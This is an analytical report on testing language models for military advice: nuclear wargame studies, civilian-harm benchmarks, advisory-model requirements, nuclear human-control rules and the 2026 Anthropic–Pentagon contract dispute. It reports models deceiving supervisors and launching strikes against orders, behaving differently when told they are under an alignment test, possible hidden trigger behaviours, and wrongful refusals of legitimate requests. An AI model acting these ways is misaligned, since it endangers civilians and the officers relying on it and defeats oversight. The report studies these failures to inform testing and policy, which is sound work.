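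In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents.

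| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level on Payne's scale in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because a threat to launch a strategic strike ranks above tactical use on the scale and so seems to be counted. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini chose all-out war once.

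Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and won none of them. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one time frame may be dangerous in another. That is a sensible warning to testers, but each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of the scenarios may also have affected the results.

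No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. But the rules rewarded escalation: whichever side took the more forceful action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and enough territory won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, and no real lives were at stake. The games are good evidence that these models will escalate towards nuclear war when the rules reward it, but weaker evidence about a real crisis. Since no people played, nobody knows whether officers would have behaved differently under the same rules.

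### Measuring legal risk and civilian harm

Drinkall tested something closer to the law of targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, each lasting several turns. The benchmark has four measures:

- The Civilian Target Rate measures how readily a model attacks civilian objects.
- The Dual-use Target Rate does the same for objects that serve both civilians and the military, such as a power station, where an attack may or may not be lawful.
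- The mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value expresses the average civilian harm that a model's strikes would cause.
- The maximum value picks out the worst strike.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The mean casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, that value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a single-question test would not have shown.

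The Civilian Target Rate comes closest to a usable requirement, because the law sets the threshold. A model should never propose an attack on an object that the scenario clearly identifies as civilian. By the 3/n rule, 300 simulations without such a proposal would support an upper limit on the rate of about one simulation in 100. The casualty values are more useful for comparing models than for predicting deaths, because the simulation itself sets the harm from each kind of strike. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

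In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz draw on these results and those of Rivera and colleagues rather than on new tests. They argue that if two states let such models guide their decisions, no arms control agreement between them would be enforceable, because neither could verify what the other's model would do.

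The argument is strongest for a model that can act. A model without access to weapons can't launch anything against orders. It can still deceive the person it advises, though, and a misleading briefing is harder to spot than an unauthorised launch.

### How small changes in a question alter the advice

Researchers published several tests of newer models in 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the state and the framing, shuffled the answer options and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these answers recommended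 threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

The five answers to a crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Unanimity is a strict test, and even a model that gave its usual answer 84.5 per cent of the time would pass it on only about 43 per cent of questions (0.845<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.43). But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on 83 per cent of questions, and the real figure was 67 per cent, so the instability is concentrated in some of the questions. On 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and an officer who asked only once could not have known that the advice might change.

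But consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often. Differences in the advice given to different countries aren't always errors, either. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, and Jensen and colleagues say this gap may partly reflect those states' real policies.

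Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language can affect a model's advice at least as much as nationality. Nine models advised a nuclear power on whether to destroy a rival that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

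Touchent presented the task as a board game, made a launch the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt, so the high launch rates are weak evidence of how a model would advise a commander in a real war. The differences between versions are more informative. An order to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though it changed nothing about the crisis.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. They included the newest models with published results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The average rating was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and cut the average to 7.3. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian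 casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. A buyer who announces a safety test may therefore measure behaviour that disappears once the staff starts using the model.

The wording of a prompt can also improve the advice. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Stressing norms in the prompt greatly reduced escalation. A staff could put a reminder about norms in its standing instructions, but would have to test whether it still works when an officer follows it with an angry question.

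### Playing a leader and advising one

In the studies by Payne, Drinkall and Chupilkin, language models played the decision-makers. In those by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, the models gave recommendations, but there was no staff to question them. A model that gives bad advice may do less harm than one that makes bad decisions, because people can ignore the advice. But it could also do harm that no single leader can, if twenty headquarters consult the same model and receive the same mistaken advice.

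How people respond to the advice matters as much as what the model writes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy at West Point were better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. This suggests that training may help, although a survey can't reproduce the fatigue of a real crisis. The study also warns that some risks come from decisions at the top of an organisation. If a commander cuts planning time from a day to ten minutes, even well-trained officers have no chance to disagree with the model.

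A better experiment would give the same exercise to many staffs, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and have judges rate the plans without knowing which half produced them. It would also supply the human baseline that most of these studies lack. Without one, nobody can apply the British rule that an AI system should be at least as safe as what it replaces. Jensen and colleagues left out a baseline because experts can disagree so much that a fair sample would have to be large. That disagreement also limits what anyone can require of a model. If experts split 60 to 40 over a scenario, a model that always gives the same answer is more consistent than the experts, but its answer isn't necessarily better than theirs.

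### Requirements for an advisory model

A buyer can write requirements for how a model gives advice even when nobody can say which advice is right. The figures below are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible requirement | How a poor model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Barred uses | The model cannot send orders, and in 500 attempts testers never get it to declare an attack lawful | Officers take the question to another chatbot |
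| Consistency | The recommended level of force stays the same in 95 of 100 rewordings that change no facts | It gives the same answer to everything |
| Uncertainty | Of 400 forecasts labelled "80 per cent likely", between 76 and 84 per cent come true | It forecasts only easy things |
| Dissent | Every set of plans includes the least forceful workable one and the best case against the favourite | It describes the restrained plan so badly that nobody would choose it |
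| Record | Auditors can reconstruct exactly what the commander saw in 20 of 20 past decisions | An officer passes on the advice by word of mouth |

Barring a use makes sense when one mistake would be intolerable or when nobody can measure the mistakes. Judging proportionality is a good candidate for such a bar. A model can list the buildings near a target, but if it also wrote that the expected deaths would not be excessive, a tired officer might take the question as settled. Keeping the model disconnected from the system that transmits orders is safer than telling it in the prompt not to send them, because a cleverly worded request could get around the instruction. A supplier may add its own limits by contract.

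For the consistency test, the team could take 200 scenarios and repeat, reword, reorder and translate each one. It should also change one decisive fact, for example by revealing that the approaching aircraft is an airliner, and check that the advice changes. Otherwise a model that recommends "monitor the situation" every time would get a perfect score. A deadline is a harder case because it can be a good reason to act. The deadline should then be listed as the reason in the advice, so that the commander can ask whether it is real. Testers should mix their questions into ordinary exercises without announcing them, given what Chupilkin found.

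A model's stated uncertainty can be tested only on claims that turn out to be true or false, such as "the bridge will be open by Thursday". Putting "80 per cent" on a judgement nobody can check, such as "a show of force is the best response", adds nothing useful, so the buyer could forbid such figures. The range in the table allows for chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would miss by up to about four percentage points in a sample of 400.

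Omissions are the hardest mistakes for a reader to notice. Payne's models never conceded anything, and a commander given three forceful plans by such a model may not think of a fourth. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead, so a fixed list of answers can also hide moderate options. Testers could ask experts to list the workable plans in advance, then count how many the model leaves out. In daily use, one officer should write down a plan before reading the model's. Running the same model again is a poor substitute, because the second run may repeat the first run's mistake, as the Patriot batteries did near Karbala.

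The log has to include every answer the model gives, even those the staff discard. If a model recommends a threat of force in one run out of five, an officer who favours a threat and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If only that answer reaches the commander, it looks like independent support for the officer's view. The log should also include every question, the model version, the documents supplied and any changes the staff made before the briefing.

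### Why nuclear weapons get a fixed rule

None of this testing can establish an acceptable error rate for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody can weigh a mistaken nuclear war against the minutes saved by using software, and there have been too few nuclear crises to test the software on. States have instead adopted the rule that a person must decide whether to launch, regardless of how well the software performs.

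The usual example in favour of the rule is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify his leaders, but he judged the warning a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov was useful because he was willing to disbelieve the system, but an officer trained to pass on every warning would also have satisfied a rule about human involvement.

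Under section 1638 of the US defence act that became law in December 2024, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from command authorities or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of ..." to use nuclear weapons, according to the text on CustomsMobile. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", and its wording ("should not") is softer than a ban. Another measure, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation.

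The law protects the steps that carry out the President's decision but is much less clear about the advice that leads to it. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. Under that interpretation, a President who gave the order in person would comply even if a language model had summarised the warning, estimated the enemy's intentions and listed the options.

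Other nuclear powers have made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements.

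Presidents Trump and Xi seemed to go further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent more fully, as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These are different rules. An air-defence battery in automatic mode might violate the broader first rule but probably not the second, depending on what counts as "major".

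*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A vague understanding can still be useful because it gives officials on both sides a reason to keep talking. But until the governments explain it, an officer in either army can't tell what it requires, and neither side can easily show that the other has broken it.

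Even a precise rule would be hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a launch needs two people to turn keys, but couldn't tell whether those people, or the leader who gave the order, had relied on a model's summary. Each state can at least control its own reliance on such summaries, for example by requiring that its leader see the original sensor data and an assessment that people wrote without the model.

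## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies build most of the language models that advise commanders, and their contracts can limit how the models are used. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops Claude, disputed two such limits. Both said they wanted lawful, dependable AI, but they disagreed about who may turn such principles into binding limits: the government that uses the model, the company that makes it, or Congress.

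### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

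In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for its whole staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's AI services contracts.

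Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, which would let officials exclude its products from sensitive systems. Hegseth said the department might instead declare Claude essential under the Defense Production Act and compel the company to supply it without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

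The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Negotiations continued during this period. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract on 4 March, writing "I think we are very close here".

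### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
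| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. The majority held that the question under the 2018 law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions are no defence. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that nearby words such as "sabotage" limit "manipulate" to deceptive acts, which leaves out a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026),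 the appeals court pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits for years without retaliation. The California court put more weight on what officials wrote in February and March, including their complaint that the company was hostile in the press.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The court seems not to have decided by early December. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in force, while the California court had set aside the other designation and held the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic unlawful.

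The litigation is about how far the government may go, beyond declining to buy its products, against a supplier that refuses its terms. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Neither court ruled on whether the two limits were wise.

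### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI has publicly said that the agreement allows all lawful uses but also contains red lines much like Anthropic's. The model runs only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

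That clause largely restates existing rules. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the clause would presumably permit them too, whereas Anthropic's limit ruled them out. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would give some protection if the Pentagon later loosened them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor's deal on the day Anthropic lost its own, and nobody has published evidence of how well the software works.

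Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the company's concerns. If so, the Pentagon could replace Claude instead of accepting Anthropic's limits, but the fact that those vendors hadn't raised the concerns doesn't show that their models perform any better.

### The rules for suppliers in NSPM-11

In June the White House turned its position into policy with NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to the CFR analysis, the dispute was about who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The NSPM-11 clause addresses control, and Hegseth's January order addresses lawful use.

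The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including work they do as subcontractors. It doesn't define a pattern, so a company can't tell whether refusing the same clause in three negotiations would count. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example for an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense linked the waiver to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was already using.

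The ban on disabling a system is easier to test than most principles. Inspectors could cut every connection to the supplier for 90 days and check that no expired licence or missing password server stops the model from working. They could also compare the model's files with the approved version each week. The wording is less clear about a model that its makers trained to refuse some requests. Such refusals presumably comply if the Pentagon knew about and accepted them before delivery, but not if they were hidden. Hidden refusals would also be much harder for inspectors to find.

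### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone may use it. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

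A supplier may still hear about its model's use from other people. In his memo, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the record contains no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it. Chance conversations are a poor way to enforce a contract, and this one evidently alarmed the department.

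These facts undermine the fear of a "kill switch", and in the California case the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. In the appeal, the government worried that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a model before delivery that testing might miss, according to a company filing quoted by Law & Crime. A related reason the appeals court sided with the government was that Anthropic shapes each new version by training it, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

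The worry about hidden limits is technically reasonable, because ordinary tests would probably miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, just as the patrol boat's trials would miss a rare pattern on a hull. But any supplier could hide such a behaviour. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

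### Four ways to limit a model's use

| Limit | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Tells officials what they agreed to, and gives the supplier a legal remedy | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| A model trained to refuse | Works on any network without help from the supplier | Users can reword a request or split it up, and the model may refuse legitimate requests |
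| A restricted place of deployment | Keeps the model off drones and missiles that must work without a link | A model in a data centre can still pick targets for a connected drone, or search through citizens' records |
| Monitoring by the supplier | Can reveal a pattern of misuse that no single request shows | The supplier needs to see the prompts, which a classified network prevents |

Anthropic's two limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, so it relied on officials to keep their word and on lawyers to tell those officials when they were breaking it. That can work reasonably well in a large bureaucracy, where many people would have to ignore the contract, but it works less well for a small secret programme.

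Restricting a model to data centres does more to prevent its use in autonomous weapons than in mass surveillance. A drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a distant data centre, but mass surveillance already takes place in data centres.

The government can use the same tools to monitor itself. The military version of Claude already has risk scores, and an inspector outside the unit's chain of command could read them every month. This would give some of the protection of supplier monitoring without showing a company any secret prompts.

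### A refusal in the middle of an operation

Suppose drones are approaching a base, and an officer asks a model which ones the crew should intercept first. The model's makers trained it not to choose targets for autonomous weapons. It mistakes the officer's question for a request to do that and declines to answer. The officer rewords the question twice and loses 40 seconds.

A civilian agency had a similar problem in 2025. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its contractors on a fix, but a base under attack would not have time for that.

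If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 and a headquarters makes 200 requests in a night, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18 per cent. Testing for wrongful refusals costs much less than testing a patrol boat. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 realistic requests without a wrongful refusal would support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate, and a computer can send that many in an afternoon. The requests should come from real exercises, because officers under pressure write in fragments and slang that a tidy test set would lack.

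The supplier can't repair the model during the attack, so the unit needs its own fallback, such as a second company's model or a written order of priority. The model should also refuse openly, because the officer might act on a deliberately weak answer.

A contract can cause delay too. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. But if Michael described the offer correctly, it was badly designed, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond. The parties could have agreed on exceptions in advance or left them out.

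### A use that nobody tested

In the opposite case, the model follows instructions in a job nobody has tested it for. Suppose testers approved a model for summarising intelligence after 98 of its 100 summaries were good. A unit short of analysts then connects it to software that assigns drones to targets. A sensor reports "lorry 55 per cent, ambulance 45 per cent", and the model passes on only "lorry". Omitting that caveat from a ten-page summary might barely lower the model's test score, but here it sends a drone towards what may be an ambulance. If the sensors produce 20 such uncertain reports a night and the model drops the caveat from one in ten, two drones a night are sent out on descriptions that omit the uncertainty.

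The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't prevent this mistake, because a use can be lawful in general while a particular model is bad at it. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 might prevent it, but the unit may think of the model as office software and never apply them. Anthropic's limit would have barred the connection if the drones attacked without a person's decision, but the company wouldn't have seen the breach. The limit also wouldn't have applied if an officer had approved each target in three seconds.

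A technical limit would be more dependable. The model's operating envelope could list the programs that may receive its output, and a gateway could block every other connection until someone has tested the new use and signed for it. The gateway would work equally well whether the supplier, the Pentagon or Congress required it.

### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that the elected President should control the armed forces, not the unelected managers of a software company. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The law already restricts what the military may do, and courts, inspectors and Congress can enforce it. The government also needs suppliers it can depend on. If ten companies each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to know which model was running before asking it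 anything, and any company could add to its list at the next renewal.

These are serious points, but executive officials usually decide what "lawful" means in the first place, often in secret, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons policy. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is right, the two limits would have had little practical effect on it. The government could answer that it was refusing to set a precedent, and that no one can know months ahead what a war will require.

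Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A developer knows things about its model that a buyer doesn't, and Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also argued that the law has gaps, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that legislators did not foresee. An agency might lawfully hold travel, purchase and location records that reveal little separately, and a model could combine them into a file on every citizen.

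The weakness of this position is that a private company would be using a contract to fill a gap in public law, on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a respectable reason not to sell something but isn't a technical finding. The government's response was also weak, because within days it threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential and then excluded the company as a danger. The California court thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

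### What tests could settle

Engineers could test the claim about reliability. They would choose a version of the model, a task and a set of operating conditions, such as telling military lorries from civilian ones under jamming. An independent team would set the tolerable error rate before the trials began. If the model's error rate was below that limit, the reliability objection would fail for that version and use. If it was above the limit, the weapon would be unsafe even if its use were legally authorised.

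Testing a weapon can't settle whether the company or the government should have the final say. However accurate or inaccurate the weapon is, people can still disagree about whether a company may withhold it and whether a government may insist on buying it.

The difference is clearest in the case of surveillance. Anthropic raised one technical problem, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model would solve that problem but strengthen the main objection, because accurate surveillance of a whole population is more powerful than inaccurate surveillance.

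Anthropic and the Pentagon could have found out how much of their dispute over weapons was technical by drafting a limit that would expire once the technology proved reliable. For example, the contract could have barred autonomous attacks until the Pentagon's testing office reported 3,000 realistic trials without an attack on the wrong object. Anthropic would have had no permanent veto, and the Pentagon would have given up only uses for which it had no evidence of reliability. If either side had still refused, the disagreement would have been about authority.

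### Leaving the limits to Congress

A third view is that neither a company nor the Pentagon should set such limits alone. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

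A statute would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, and legislators would have to defend it in public. It would also answer the government's best objection, since voters elect Congress too. But legislators are slow (the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons are still unfinished), and they know less than developers about how models fail. Any error rate set in a statute would soon be out of date, so Congress might do better to decide which uses need independent testing, who may approve them and what the Pentagon must report.

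Even the present dispute depends on what Congress wrote. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic is arguing its own case, but Judge Henderson also thought the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. An engineer at that supplier who found that a model fails in a proposed use would then have a reason to keep quiet. Congress could reduce that danger by stating that a supplier may disclose a known failure mode, or decline to sell for a use it has not tested, without being labelled a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon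 could still buy from someone else.
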